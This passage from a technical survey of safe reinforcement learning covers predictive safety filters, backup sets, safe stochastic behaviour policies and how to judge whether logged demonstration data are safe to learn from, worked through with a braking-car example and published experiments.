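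The length of the plan affects which actions are allowed. At 10 m/s, the car needs at least two seconds to stop. With 20 steps of 0.1 seconds, its only acceptable plan is to brake fully from the first step. With 21 steps, it may coast first, and the allowed range is again −5 to 0 m/s². With 15 steps, there is no acceptable plan. An engineer can allow more actions by lengthening the plan, which requires more computing, or by finding a larger terminal set.

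A *predictive safety filter* uses the same planning method to check actions proposed by another policy. In *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018), a reinforcement learner proposes an action, and the filter searches for a safe plan whose first action is as close as possible to the proposal. If the proposed action can begin a safe plan, it passes unchanged. For example, if a learner proposes accelerating at 2 m/s² when the car is at 11 metres and moving at 10 m/s, a filter that plans 21 steps ahead changes this to coasting. The actions that pass unchanged can serve as the allowed actions for a behaviour policy.

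If the filter can't find a new full-length plan, it falls back to planning over the remaining steps of the last successful plan. When those run out, it switches to the terminal controller.

Wabersich and Zeilinger tested their filter on a simulated pendulum that had to swing from hanging down to pointing up without going more than 5 degrees past upright. The initial data covered only the region around the hanging position, which was also the terminal set. The learner succeeded after eight attempts without breaking a limit, and the filter intervened less as the model improved. Without the filter, the learner broke the limits. The test shows that the method can work, but one simulated system with two state variables is weak evidence about larger machines.

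The solver may fail to find a plan because the real system has moved slightly differently from the model. Many engineers therefore let the plan exceed its limits, with a large penalty for doing so. Fici and colleagues do this for their balancing robot. The program then always has a solution, but the state is no longer guaranteed to stay within its limits. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) instead uses such softened limits for recovery. If the system leaves the region where the original filter has a plan, a second program steers it back.

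### Backup sets

MPC searches for a safe plan at every step, while a *backup set* needs only a fixed backup policy and a simulation. The set contains all states from which the backup policy safely reaches a small control-invariant set B within a time limit T. Yun and colleagues' quadrotor was an example of this approach.

*Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2021) gives a theorem that this set is control-invariant and contains B for every T above zero. The set can only grow as T increases. For the car, B is again "standing still" and the backup policy is "brake fully". With T at two seconds, the backup set is d ≥ v²/10 and v ≤ 10. At 10 m/s and 11 metres from the wall, the allowed accelerations are again −5 to 0 m/s². But a car at 10 m/s may not accelerate even if the wall is a kilometre away, because it could then no longer stop within two seconds.

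The main advantage is that the engineer has to certify only B. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs via Reduced Order Models* (2023) calls this considerably easier than verifying that the whole safe set is control-invariant. A natural choice for B is a Lyapunov level set around a resting point, as *Uncertainty Estimators for Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2025) suggests. Outside B, the backup policy needs no proof, since the simulation shows whether it works from the current state. It can even be a neural network, as in the work of Yun and colleagues and of Rabiee and Safari (2025), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*.

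The simplest way to check an action is to predict the state it leads to and simulate the backup policy from there. This suits a behaviour policy with a few possible actions. With continuous actions, an engineer can turn the set into a control barrier function. Let h(s) be the smaller of the lowest safety margin during the backup run from s and the margin by which the run ends inside B. The barrier condition then gives one linear inequality for each point along the run. The backup policy's action satisfies all of them, so there is always a permitted action within the actuator limits.

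In Yun and colleagues' method, the computation for a run grows with the number of points in the run and with at most the cube of the dimension, whereas on a grid it grows exponentially with the dimension. Their quadrotor checks 101 points along each run. With a single ceiling limit, this produces 110 inequalities, and a decision takes 0.62 milliseconds on one graphics card. Adding two walls raises these figures to 312 inequalities and 0.82 milliseconds.

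If a weak backup policy makes the set too small, an engineer can improve the policy, extend T or enlarge B. *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (2026) uses optimisation over polynomials to find a larger B that respects the actuator limits.

### Margins for error, disturbance and time

All four constructions need a margin for errors in the model. If the car's brakes are 10 per cent weaker than assumed, they provide 4.5 m/s² and the safe set becomes d ≥ v²/9. At 10 m/s the car then needs 11.1 metres to stop, so braking 11 metres from the wall is too late. A slope or gust that pushes the car towards the wall at up to 0.5 m/s² has the same effect. If both can happen together, the car may have only 4 m/s² of braking and need 12.5 metres.

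The engineer must include this margin in the set from the start. If the car is slightly outside d ≥ v²/10, the barrier condition requires braking at more than 5 m/s², which is impossible. *Tunable Input-to-State Safety with Input Constraints* (2026) covers the general case of this conflict. It strengthens the barrier condition by an amount that varies with h, and gives a guarantee under disturbance only if some action within the actuator limits still satisfies the stronger condition.

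Some modelling errors need no margin because they make the real system safer than the model. Ames and colleagues leave out air resistance when deriving their barrier functions for cruise control. Air resistance helps the car slow down, so the functions still work when it is present.

In MPC, the error can grow with every predicted step, so later states in a plan need larger margins. Adding these margins is called *constraint tightening*. Their size depends on how well feedback corrects errors. In Fici and colleagues' controller, each step keeps 81.5 per cent of the previous error bound and adds the error from one new disturbance, so the bound levels off at about 5.4 times the error of a single step. In the pendulum test, feedback corrects errors much more slowly, and the tightening grows from 2 per cent of each limit after one step to about 38 per cent after 20. Wabersich and Zeilinger chose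 these settings by simulating sampled cases, so the guarantee in that test depends on the samples being representative.

A backup set needs a similar margin along the simulated run. *Disturbance-Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2024) subtracts an allowance for disturbances from the safety value at each point. A further allowance covers the gaps between points, because a run can be safe at every point checked and still break a limit in between. *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2021) handles these gaps by tightening the finite number of conditions checked.

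The time between control steps causes errors even when the model is perfect. The barrier inequality applies at a single instant, but the car holds its acceleration for 0.1 seconds. With γ at 10, the inequality permits an acceleration of 5 m/s² when the car is moving at 10 m/s with 12 metres left, while the exact calculation allows only 4.8. At 5 m/s², the car ends the step with 5 centimetres less than it needs to stop. With γ at 20, the inequality permits the same acceleration with 11 metres left, and the car ends the step more than a metre short.

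Choosing a smaller γ or acting more often reduces this error. For a behaviour policy, checking the state at the end of the step directly is safer, as in the calculation that gave −5 to 0 m/s². The usual theorem about barrier functions assumes that the action varies continuously with the state, which is not true of a policy that draws a random action every 0.1 seconds. Any delay between measuring and braking needs a separate margin. At 10 m/s, a delay of 0.2 seconds adds 2 metres to the stopping distance.

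### Choosing among the four

Engineers often combine these constructions. A Lyapunov level set can serve as the terminal set for MPC or as the small set B for a backup policy, and a backup set can supply a control barrier function. The choice depends mainly on how the engineer can certify a region large enough for the task.

| Construction | Model knowledge | Dimension | Computing per decision | Suitable when |
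|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID or LQR with a Lyapunov level set | A model near one target, with a bound on its error | Manageable in high dimensions if V is quadratic, but the certified region may be tiny | A few multiplications | The system works close to one target and has a small processor |
| Control barrier function | Equations of motion, actuator limits and a function h checked against both | Low, unless the system's structure supplies h | A small quadratic program | A formula for the set is available, as for the braking car |
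| MPC or a predictive safety filter | A predictive model with an error bound, and a terminal set | Moderate to high, with a cost that grows with the dimension and the length of the plan | An optimisation over the whole plan, usually the most expensive | The limits are complicated and the processor can solve the problem within one control step |
| Backup set | A simulator with an error bound, a small certified set and a backup policy | Ten in Yun and colleagues' tests | One simulated run for each action checked, or one run and a quadratic program | A reliable emergency manoeuvre exists but the full control-invariant set is too hard to compute |

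## Adding randomness without leaving the set

Most controllers take exactly one action in each state. Suppose the braking car is moving at 10 m/s, 11 metres from the wall. As calculated earlier, its allowed accelerations run from −5 to 0 m/s², but its controller always brakes at 2 m/s² in that state. The data contain no example of braking at 1 or 3 m/s² there, so a learner can only guess the value of those actions from other examples. A support constraint would rule them out anyway, because the only policy within the support of a deterministic controller is the controller itself.

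A behaviour policy therefore needs some randomness around the controller's action. If the engineer adds this randomness carelessly, the car can leave a set that it would never leave under the controller alone.

### Two forms of Gaussian noise

For continuous actions, Lim and colleagues use two forms of random policy. One adds noise with a fixed standard deviation σ to a mean action μ(s) and clips the result to the actuator range:

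a = clip(μ(s) + w, a_min, a_max), with w drawn from N(0, σ²).

In the other form, a neural network outputs both a mean and a standard deviation for each state. The policy draws a number from that Gaussian and squashes it with the function tanh, whose values lie strictly between −1 and 1:

a = tanh(z), with z drawn from N(μ(s), σ(s)²).

The policy then scales the result to the actuator range, so for a car that can accelerate or brake at up to 5 m/s², the action is 5 tanh(z). Because σ depends on the state, the policy can vary its actions widely on an open road and very little near the wall.

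Both forms keep the action within the machine's physical limits, but these differ from the allowed range. The car's actuators cover −5 to 5 m/s², so clipping leaves a draw of +1 unchanged, although every positive acceleration is forbidden at 11 metres. If the mean is −2 and the standard deviation is 1, zero lies two standard deviations above the mean, and the chance of a forbidden acceleration is 2.3 per cent per step. Over 100 steps of equal risk, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.977¹⁰⁰, or about 90 per cent.

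A single forbidden step can cause a crash. If the car accelerates at 0.5 m/s² for a tenth of a second, it will hit the wall at about 1 m/s even if it then brakes fully.

The tanh form does slightly worse here. With a median of −2 and a similar spread, it produces a forbidden acceleration in about 3.8 per cent of steps. When the car is 10 metres from the wall, the only allowed action is full braking, which tanh never quite reaches.

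Halving the standard deviation of the clipped noise to 0.5 reduces the risk over 100 steps to about 0.3 per cent. But the car then explores a narrower range, and some risk remains. To remove it, the engineer has to change the distribution, which also affects the behaviour policy's density. A learner needs that density to calculate a KL penalty.

### Truncation and rejection sampling

Truncation sets the density to zero outside the allowed range and scales up the rest. If p is the original density and Z is the total probability of the allowed actions under p, the new density at an allowed action a is p(a)/Z. For the car at 11 metres, Z is 0.976, so the density rises by about 2.5 per cent everywhere between −5 and 0. Every action in that range stays in the support, and the mean shifts only from −2 to −2.05.

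To sample a single action between two limits, the program draws a random number between the limits' cumulative probabilities and looks up the action with that cumulative probability. *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions* (2025) extends this to several actions, if each has its own limits and independent noise. The density is then a product of one-dimensional densities, and the entropy, a measure of how random the policy is, has an exact formula.

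Sampling is harder when the limits are coupled, for example when the permitted steering angle depends on how hard the car brakes. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) uses a random walk for such sets. Starting from a point in the set, the program repeatedly picks a random direction and draws a new point along that line from the truncated density. It takes N³ steps to sample each N-dimensional action, and the normalising constant Z requires a separate numerical integration.

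Rejection sampling produces the same distribution without calculating Z. The program draws from the original Gaussian until it gets an allowed action. This takes 1/Z draws on average, which is about 1.02 at 11 metres and about three at 10.5 metres, where the car must brake at about 2.5 m/s² or more. If the allowed range is very narrow or far from the mean, sampling can take too long for a controller that acts ten times a second. Limiting the number of draws solves this, but the program then needs a fallback action, and that exact action has a nonzero probability of being chosen.

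The learner still needs Z for the KL divergence. Let π and b be two Gaussians, truncated to the same allowed set. The divergence between the truncated policies is the average of

ln π(a) − ln b(a) + ln Z_b − ln Z_π

over actions drawn from the truncated π. Suppose that at 10.5 metres b has a mean of −2, π has a mean of −4, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The divergence is about 0.8, but a program that left out the two Z terms would get 1.7.

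The same term appears in policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy's parameters in the direction that raises the expected return. Computing that direction requires the gradient of the log density, which for a truncated policy includes −∇ ln Z. Stolz and colleagues could not calculate this term for their sets, so they treated Z as constant. They suggest that this may explain why the truncated policy learned slightly less well than their other methods.

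### Mapping actions into the allowed set

Continuous action masking rescales the actuator range to fit the allowed range. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues propose a linear map that sends the lowest action to the lowest allowed action and the highest action to the highest allowed action. For the car at 11 metres, the map is a/2 − 2.5, so full braking is unchanged and full acceleration becomes coasting.

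The map also changes actions that were already safe. It turns the controller's action of −2 into −3.5 and halves the width of the noise. This matters little to a learner that trains with the map from the start, but it distorts an existing controller. An engineer can avoid the distortion by applying the inverse map to the controller's action before adding noise.

Stolz and colleagues extend the idea to convex sets of other shapes. Their *ray mask* takes the line from the centre of the allowed set through the proposed action and shrinks distances along it so that the edge of the actuator range lands on the edge of the allowed set. For the car, this changes a proposed action of −2 to −2.33. Their *generator mask* describes the allowed set as a centre plus a weighted sum of fixed vectors, and the policy chooses the weights, each between −1 and 1.

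The original draws must stay within the actuator range, or the map will send some of them outside the allowed set. Stolz and colleagues write the policy under the generator mask as a Gaussian, which is unbounded, so an implementation must also bound the weights. Squashing the weights with tanh bounds them and keeps the density smooth, whereas clipping them puts positive probability on the limits themselves.

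The linear map and the ray mask are convenient for KL terms because each allowed action comes from exactly one original action, so the density changes by a known factor. If the behaviour policy and the learner use the same map in each state, this factor cancels, and the KL divergence between them is the same as before the mapping. The factor also doesn't depend on the policy's parameters, so the policy-gradient formula can keep using the original log density. The generator mask is generally not one-to-one, since several combinations of weights can give the same action.

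### Projection onto the boundary

Projection replaces a forbidden action with the nearest allowed one, as the predictive safety filter does. The engineer has to project after adding noise, because noise can make a projected action forbidden again. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that projects the mean action, adds noise, and then projects a second time for this reason.

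For the car at 11 metres, projection changes every positive draw to exactly zero, so the policy coasts in 2.3 per cent of steps. Coasting leaves the car on the boundary of the control-invariant set, with no margin for error. A truncated policy has zero probability of choosing exactly zero. The difference grows as the car gets closer, and at 10.5 metres projection moves more than two-thirds of all draws to the weakest permitted braking. Krasowski and colleagues also note that, in exploration generally, a policy with projection tries actions on the boundary disproportionately often.

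The resulting policy has no ordinary density. Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, call the concentration of probability on the boundary "Dirac-like", after the spike that puts a positive probability on a single point. A program that used the Gaussian formula at zero would get a density of 0.054 and miss the 2.3 per cent probability of choosing exactly zero. If a learner's policy puts positive probability on a single point where the behaviour policy puts none, the KL divergence is infinite. If both policies use the same projection, their divergence is at most the divergence between their original Gaussians, because applying the same function to two distributions cannot increase their divergence.

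Gros and colleagues show how to correct the policy gradient. For a stochastic policy, the gradient is the average of

∇ ln π(a|s) · A(s, a),

where the advantage A is how much better action a is than the policy's average in state s. With projection, the two factors need different actions. If the policy draws 0.7 and the car coasts, the log density must use 0.7 and the advantage must use 0. The estimate is then unbiased.

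A deterministic policy has a problem that is harder to fix. If it proposes an acceleration of 3 m/s², changing the proposal to 2 has no effect because the car coasts in both cases. The gradient is therefore zero, and the learner gets no signal to propose less. With several actions, Gros and colleagues' correction keeps only the part of the gradient that runs along the boundary. Without this correction, the gradient is generally biased.

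Projection causes another problem for Q-learning, because the allowed action nearest to the one with the highest Q-value may itself have a low value. Suppose that accelerating at 1 m/s² has the highest Q-value but is forbidden, that braking at 4 m/s² has the highest value among the allowed actions, and that coasting is allowed but has a low value. Projection replaces accelerating with coasting, because coasting is the nearest allowed action. Gros and colleagues recommend searching for the highest Q-value among only the allowed actions instead, both when acting and when calculating the learner's targets.

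Markgraf and colleagues compared treating projection as part of the environment during training with calculating gradients through it as part of the policy. They prove that the two methods give identical updates for a common kind of stochastic learner. They also tested both on a pendulum, a quadrotor, a navigation task and a building's energy system. With a deterministic learner, calculating gradients through the projection caused some training runs to fail, and treating it as part of the environment worked clearly better on three of the four tasks. Extra penalties for proposing forbidden actions removed this difference in performance, but calculating gradients through the projection took 3 to 12 times as long.

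Yun and colleagues train their quadrotor policy through a projection of this kind and prove that the projection layer doesn't limit which safe policies the network can approximate. The proof covers only what the network can represent, so it doesn't rule out the training failures Markgraf and colleagues observed.

### Leaving room for bounded noise

The engineer can also keep the noise unchanged and move the mean away from the limits. This requires bounded noise, such as a Gaussian truncated at ±1 m/s². At 11 metres, a mean between −4 and −1 m/s² then keeps every possible action within the allowed range, so the controller's choice of −2 m/s² needs no correction. The action density is the noise density centred on the mean.

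With the simple density, a behaviour policy centred on −2 covers only −3 to −1, although the allowed range is much wider. If the learner uses the same noise centred on −2.5, some of its actions lie outside the behaviour policy's support, and the KL divergence is infinite.

Near the wall, the allowed range becomes too narrow for the noise. The engineer can reduce the noise there, down to zero on the boundary, or treat the noise as a disturbance when calculating the set. If it is treated as a disturbance, noise of up to 1 m/s² has the same effect as the weak brakes and slope considered earlier, and 11 metres is already too close. Reducing the noise near the wall keeps the larger set but provides less varied data where the car has least room.

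### Comparative experiments

Krasowski and colleagues compared masking and projection with *action replacement*, which draws one action and, if it is forbidden, substitutes an allowed one. The substitute can be drawn uniformly from the allowed set, which adds a constant to the density there, or chosen by a backup controller, which concentrates probability on a single action. In their tests on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, all three methods were safe, and replacement performed best on average over five learning algorithms. Penalising forbidden proposals improved training further.

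Stolz and colleagues later got better results with masking. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient algorithm, and trained each method ten times on four simulated tasks. The allowed actions prevented collisions in the navigation task, kept the quadrotors in a control-invariant set, and limited the power of a walking robot. The table shows the mean return and standard deviation after training.

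| Method | Navigation | Planar quadrotor | 3D quadrotor | Walking robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without a safeguard | −71.0 ± 19.7 | −0.80 ± 0.15 | −1.00 ± 0.00 | 1.2 ± 0.1 |
| Uniform replacement | −60.2 ± 20.0 | −0.25 ± 0.03 | −0.68 ± 0.09 | 235 ± 130 |
| Ray mask | −20.5 ± 16.4 | −0.26 ± 0.05 | −0.63 ± 0.03 | 1,942 ± 993 |
| Generator mask | 18.6 ± 22.0 | −0.25 ± 0.02 | −0.68 ± 0.07 | 1,444 ± 703 |
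| Truncation | −13.7 ± 20.0 | −0.23 ± 0.02 | −0.66 ± 0.02 | Not tested |

The methods that enforced the allowed set performed almost equally well on the quadrotors, but masking did much better than replacement on the other two tasks. The shape of the allowed set may explain part of the disagreement with Krasowski and colleagues, whose masks worked only with box-shaped sets. On the planar quadrotor, Stolz and colleagues often could not find a suitable box.

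In the navigation task, the replacement policy often reached the goal during training, when it acted randomly. It seldom did so afterwards, when Stolz and colleagues ran it without noise, because part of its earlier success had come from the random substitutes.

Truncation was too slow for the walking robot, which has six action dimensions. It took about 170 times as long as PPO without a safeguard, while the ray mask took 2.7 times as long and the generator mask 1.6 times. Without the power limit, PPO got slightly more reward than the ray mask, but only 0.05 per cent of its actions would have been within the limit.

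These experiments measure how well a policy learns while the safeguard is active. None of them passes the data to a separate learner with a KL penalty, so they are only indirect evidence about behaviour policies. Truncation looks best for behaviour policies when each action has its own limits, because it covers the whole allowed range, has an exact density and doesn't concentrate probability on the boundary. When the limits are coupled, the ray mask takes less compute and still gives usable KL terms.

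With any of these methods, the log should record the action the machine carried out. If the policy draws +1 but the car coasts, logging +1 with the result of coasting would teach a Q-learner that accelerating towards the wall is harmless. Krasowski and colleagues likewise suggest that off-policy learners are better trained on the executed action, whereas learners that update only from their latest policy should benefit from the original draw.

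## Judging whether logged data are safe enough to learn from

An engineer without a suitable controller can instead fit a behaviour policy to a safe dataset, which is a log that contains no unsafe states. This is easy to check when the engineer knows which states are unsafe, but a policy fitted to a log that passes the check can still learn behaviour that leads to a crash.

### Whole runs and single steps

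Lim and colleagues' method requires transitions (single steps from one state to the next) that visit no unsafe state. But they describe their experimental data as containing only safe trajectories, which is a stricter condition.

Suppose a car coasts towards a wall at 10 m/s from 20 metres away, and the log records its state every 0.1 seconds. The car covers 1 metre per step and hits the wall on the twentieth. If the engineer deletes only that last step, each of the remaining 19 starts and ends in a safe state. But the car needs 10 metres to stop, so nine of the 19 steps end with the car too close to the wall to avoid it. A policy fitted to the 19 steps learns to coast when it should be braking fully.

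Judging whole runs would exclude this run. However, a log can also stop early, for example because the recorder failed. If it stops when the car is 9 metres from the wall, it contains no crash, even if the car could no longer avoid one. The engineer can allow for this by dropping the last two seconds of each run. Full braking stops a car travelling at 10 m/s or less within two seconds, so a car that can't avoid the wall will hit it within that time whatever it does. Any state followed by at least two seconds of safe driving was therefore recoverable. Runs that end with the car stopped need no cut.

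This reasoning fails when the outcome depends on chance. On the slippery lake, the best policy for reaching the goal falls in 3 of 17 attempts. A log of its successful crossings contains only safe runs, but a policy that copies its moves exactly will fall just as often.

### Deleted crashes

The same thing happens whenever someone removes the failures from a log. Suppose a delivery company has logged 1,000 runs. Half took a long, safe route and half took a shortcut on which one run in ten crashes. Deleting the 50 crashes leaves 950 runs, all safe from start to finish, and 450 of them (about 47 per cent) used the shortcut. A policy that copies these runs perfectly takes the shortcut equally often, so it crashes in about 4.7 per cent of runs, compared with 5 per cent for the original drivers.

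In general, if a share p of the runs takes a risky route that fails with probability q, a perfect copy of the filtered log fails with probability

pq(1 − q) / (1 − pq).

Deletion therefore helps least when failures are rare. If the shortcut crashed one time in a hundred, deletion would lower the crash rate only from 0.5 per cent to 0.4975 per cent.

A learner that tries to improve on the copied policy can produce a less safe one. The filtered log contains 450 fast deliveries by the shortcut and no crashes, so the learner assigns the shortcut the higher value. A policy that always takes the shortcut crashes in 10 per cent of runs, twice as often as the original drivers did. A support constraint doesn't prevent this, because the shortcut is within the copied policy's support.

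The engineer should instead use the crashes to find out what went wrong, then remove every run that took the same risk, including the 450 that ended well. This is impossible if someone deleted the crashes before handing over the log, because the remaining runs contain no sign that the shortcut is dangerous. The engineer then has to look for other evidence, such as gaps in the run numbers or repair bills.

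A description of the data may not settle the question either. Lim and colleagues describe their CartPole dataset as having "only safe trajectories collected by the PID controller". That could mean that the controller never tilted the pole too far, or that someone removed its bad runs.

### Interventions, recoveries and changed conditions

A run may also be safe because a person or a safety filter stepped in. If the log records the actions the policy proposed but not the ones applied, comparing the measured motion with a model of the machine can reveal the intervention. For example, if the policy proposed coasting at 10 m/s but the car was moving at 9.5 m/s a tenth of a second later, something braked at 5 m/s². Measurement noise can hide smaller corrections.

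Logging the executed action is not enough, because the log may not show why that action was taken. For example, a safety driver may have braked for a pedestrian the sensors missed. The log then contains similar states in which the car sometimes brakes and sometimes doesn't, and a policy fitted to it will do the same.

The engineer next checks whether the data include recoveries from near the boundary. A cautious driver who always brakes early leaves no examples of how to stop when the car is 10.5 metres from the wall at 10 m/s, but a policy copied from that driver can reach such a state through small errors. For each logged state, the engineer can calculate the spare distance, d − v²/10, and count the runs in which it fell below about a metre and the car still stopped in time. If there are few, the engineer can collect more by starting a trusted driver or controller from such states in a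 simulator.

Finally, data are safe only under the conditions in which they were collected. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used demonstrations of a simulated car crossing an intersection among very defensive drivers. When very aggressive drivers replaced the defensive ones, even perfect copies of the demonstrated policies became unsafe.

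### Why safe examples don't reveal the boundary

These checks assume that the engineer can say which states are unsafe. This can be hard. Drivers avoid tailgating, for example, but would struggle to define it. In such cases, the engineer may want to infer the safe set from the log.

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) shows that safe examples alone reveal little about which states are unsafe. In a grid of 25 cells, a demonstrator travels between different starting points and goals while avoiding a U-shaped region. Every visited cell must be safe, but an unvisited cell may be safe or unsafe. After four demonstrations, eight cells remain unvisited, which leaves 2⁸ = 256 possible unsafe regions.

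Chou and colleagues narrow these down by assuming that the demonstrator takes the shortest safe path. Any shorter path to the same goal must be unsafe, or the demonstrator would have taken it. If a shorter path passes through only one unvisited cell, that cell is unsafe. This leaves three of the 256 possibilities, which differ only in two cells. At least one of the two is unsafe, but no shorter path passes through just one of them, so we can't tell whether it is the first, the second or both.

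Conclusions about safety drawn from logged data depend largely on what we assume about the demonstrator. Suppose a log shows the platform robot always driving down the middle lane, which takes 20 seconds, although the edge lane would take only 11. If the driver wanted to save time, the edge lane must be dangerous, but if the driver was merely cautious, the log provides no evidence about the edge lane.

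Chou and colleagues relax the assumption for people steering a simulated car. They treat a path as certainly unsafe only if its cost is less than 90 per cent of the demonstrated path's cost, and assign a probability of being unsafe to paths with costs between 90 and 100 per cent of it. As they expected, the reconstructed region was less accurate than in their other experiments.

Even with a perfect demonstrator, the method can identify unsafe states with certainty only near the edge of the unsafe region. A path that goes deeper passes through several unknown states, and any of them could be why the demonstrator avoided that path. A behaviour policy, however, needs states that are certainly safe, and in the grid those are still only the 17 cells that the demonstrator visited.

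### Inferring a set from what the demonstrator avoided

*Inverse constraint learning* applies similar reasoning to larger systems. Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, assume that the engineer knows the dynamics and has a reference controller that pursues the task without regard for safety. The expert is supposed to follow this controller except where doing so would be unsafe. The algorithm then works in rounds:

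1. Simulate the reference controller, changing its actions where necessary to avoid the states currently classified as unsafe.
2. Compare the states it visits with those the expert visited.
3. Retrain the classifier to mark as unsafe the states that the simulated controller visits and the expert avoids.

After several rounds, the classifier labels a new set of simulated runs, and Yang and Sibai train a neural control barrier function on the labels.

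In principle, this can find more than the states where failure has already happened. Yang and Sibai cite a proof by Qadri and colleagues that an ideal version recovers every state from which the controller cannot guarantee avoiding failure, if the demonstrations cover several tasks with the same constraint or the expert's behaviour is as random as the task allows. The remaining states form the largest control-invariant set.

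If the expert leaves the reference controller's path for a reason other than safety, the classifier may mark safe states as unsafe, making the inferred safe set smaller than necessary. The demonstrations also have to cover enough of the safe region.

Yang and Sibai tested the method on four simulated systems, including a car and a quadrotor. They report that it beat two earlier ways of learning barrier functions from demonstrations and came close to a version trained with correct labels. However, their expert was the reference controller with a barrier function added, which is the kind of expert the method assumes, and human drivers are likely to be harder to learn from.

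### Inferring a set from the data alone

Some methods don't require knowing what the demonstrator wanted. *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (Robey, Hu and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the dynamics are known and that every logged state and action is an example of safe behaviour. The actions don't have to be optimal, and the examples don't have to form continuous runs.

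Robey and colleagues draw a small ball around each logged state and fit a barrier function h to three conditions:

- h is positive at the logged states.
- h is negative at points sampled from a thin layer surrounding the balls.
- At each logged state, the logged action satisfies the barrier condition.

Points in the surrounding layer count as unsafe only because they lie outside the data. Nobody has observed a failure there, so the boundary marks where the demonstrations end and may be far from any danger.

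The samples in the layer must be close enough that h cannot become positive between them. For example, if h is at most −0.1 at every sample and changes by at most 2 per metre, every point in the layer must be less than 5 centimetres from a sample. The logged states must be dense for a similar reason, so the number needed grows exponentially with the dimension, as it does for a grid.

Robey and colleagues checked all the conditions for their guarantee on a two-dimensional problem. They also applied the method to collision avoidance between two drones, using data from people playing a video game. A follow-up, *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations* (Lindemann, Robey and colleagues, 2021), allows for bounded errors in the dynamics and measurements, and tests its method in a driving simulator with camera images.

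Lindner and colleagues infer a set of safe policies instead of safe states. They describe each demonstrated policy by how much of each feature it accumulates on average, such as time spent close to another car. They assume that every safety cost is a weighted sum of these features and that each demonstrated policy keeps its average costs within unknown limits. Under these assumptions, any policy whose feature averages are a weighted average of those of the demonstrated policies is also within the limits.

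For example, suppose time spent close to another car is the only feature, and two safe drivers average 2 and 6 seconds of it per run. Any policy that averages 4 seconds is then safe in this sense, even if a few runs account for all of that time. Other limits on expected cost also allow this. Strict safety follows only if the demonstrated policies have an average cost of exactly zero. Since costs can't be negative, every policy in the inferred set then has zero cost in every run, apart from events of probability zero.

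The method doesn't require the engineer to know the dynamics or the demonstrators' goals, and the demonstrators needn't be optimal. Lindner and colleagues prove that no set larger than the method's is certain to be safe, because for any policy outside the method's set, there are possible constraints that all the demonstrations satisfy and the policy breaks. In the intersection tests, every policy found within the set was safe, including among aggressive drivers. But the car needed about 200 demonstrations to perform well, and when the optimiser found no policy within the set, the car waited before the intersection.

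### Adding examples of bad behaviour

Examples of unsafe behaviour can show where danger begins, but collecting them may hurt someone. In *Enhancing Safety in Learning from Demonstration Algorithms via Control Barrier Function Shielding*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) instead ask people to demonstrate states that are *nearly* dangerous. For example, a person moves an arm around a stationary robot that holds a cup of coffee, to show which distances feel too close. The method trains a barrier function to be negative in these states and positive in safe ones.

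For this to work, the nearly dangerous states must completely surround the dangerous ones, because a gap in the demonstrations could let the robot reach a dangerous state without first passing through a nearly dangerous one. The layer must also be thick enough for the robot's speed, because a robot that moves at 1 m/s and makes a decision every tenth of a second travels 10 centimetres between decisions. In a test where a robot cut food with a knife, Yang and colleagues report no safety violations and a 12.5 per cent improvement in task completion over conventional learning from demonstrations.

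Sometimes the bad examples already exist. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDICE*, mention recordings from cars that crashed and toxic chatbot replies that users reported. Their method uses a small set of runs labelled as bad and a large unlabelled mixture of good and bad runs. Let d(s, a) be the share of time that a set of runs spends taking action a in state s, with later steps discounted. If bad behaviour makes up a fraction α of the mixture, then

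d_good = (d_mixture − α · d_bad) / (1 − α).

The engineer doesn't know α, so the method uses the largest α that leaves no negative shares, which is the smallest value of d_mixture/d_bad over all states and actions. A classifier trained to tell the labelled runs from the unlabelled ones gives this ratio. The method then weights the unlabelled examples to match the good behaviour of an actual policy as closely as possible, and fits the new policy to the weighted data.

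The delivery company could use its 50 crashes this way. If the route is the only decision, the shortcut's share is 0.5 among all 1,000 runs and 1 among the crashes, so α is 0.5. The subtraction reduces the shortcut's share to zero, so the new policy always takes the safe route, and nobody has to identify the shortcut as the cause of the crashes.

But suppose the long route also crashes one time in a hundred, adding five crashes to the bad examples. Then α becomes 0.55, and the subtraction again removes the shortcut and leaves the long route, so the new policy crashes in 1 per cent of runs. The method removes the behaviour most over-represented among the bad examples, but other behaviours may also be dangerous.

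Jang and colleagues tested SafeDICE on five simulated control tasks against four other methods, including plain copying of the unlabelled runs. SafeDICE had the lowest average cost and the smallest share of runs over the cost limit on every task. It also had the lowest cost in the worst 10 per cent of runs on every task except Cartpole, where it did about as well as the others. It earned less reward on one task, which involved pressing buttons. These results are encouraging, but each mixture came from two kinds of trained policy, one that met the cost limit and one that did not, whereas a real log may contain many kinds of driver with different bad habits.

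### Benchmark data

Public benchmarks for safe learning usually measure safety by cost. In Safety Gym, which supplied two of the SafeDICE tasks, a simulated robot incurs a cost when it enters a marked hazard or touches an obstacle. In Lindner and colleagues' grid tests, constraints limit how often the robot may visit certain cells. A run can therefore include forbidden contact and still count as safe if the total or average cost stays within a limit.

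Jang and colleagues found no standard dataset for imitation under safety constraints, so they generated their own from the benchmarks. Their good runs came from policies with low, but not necessarily zero, costs. They deliberately mixed in bad runs because the method has to learn to tell the two apart. Some Cartpole runs started from states where breaking the constraint was unavoidable, which puts those states outside every control-invariant set.

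Such data can be useful for comparing algorithms, but they are not safe datasets in the strict sense. If the policy that produced the data sometimes enters a hazard, keeping only the zero-cost runs is the same as deleting the delivery company's crashes, and a policy fitted to those runs can inherit the risk.

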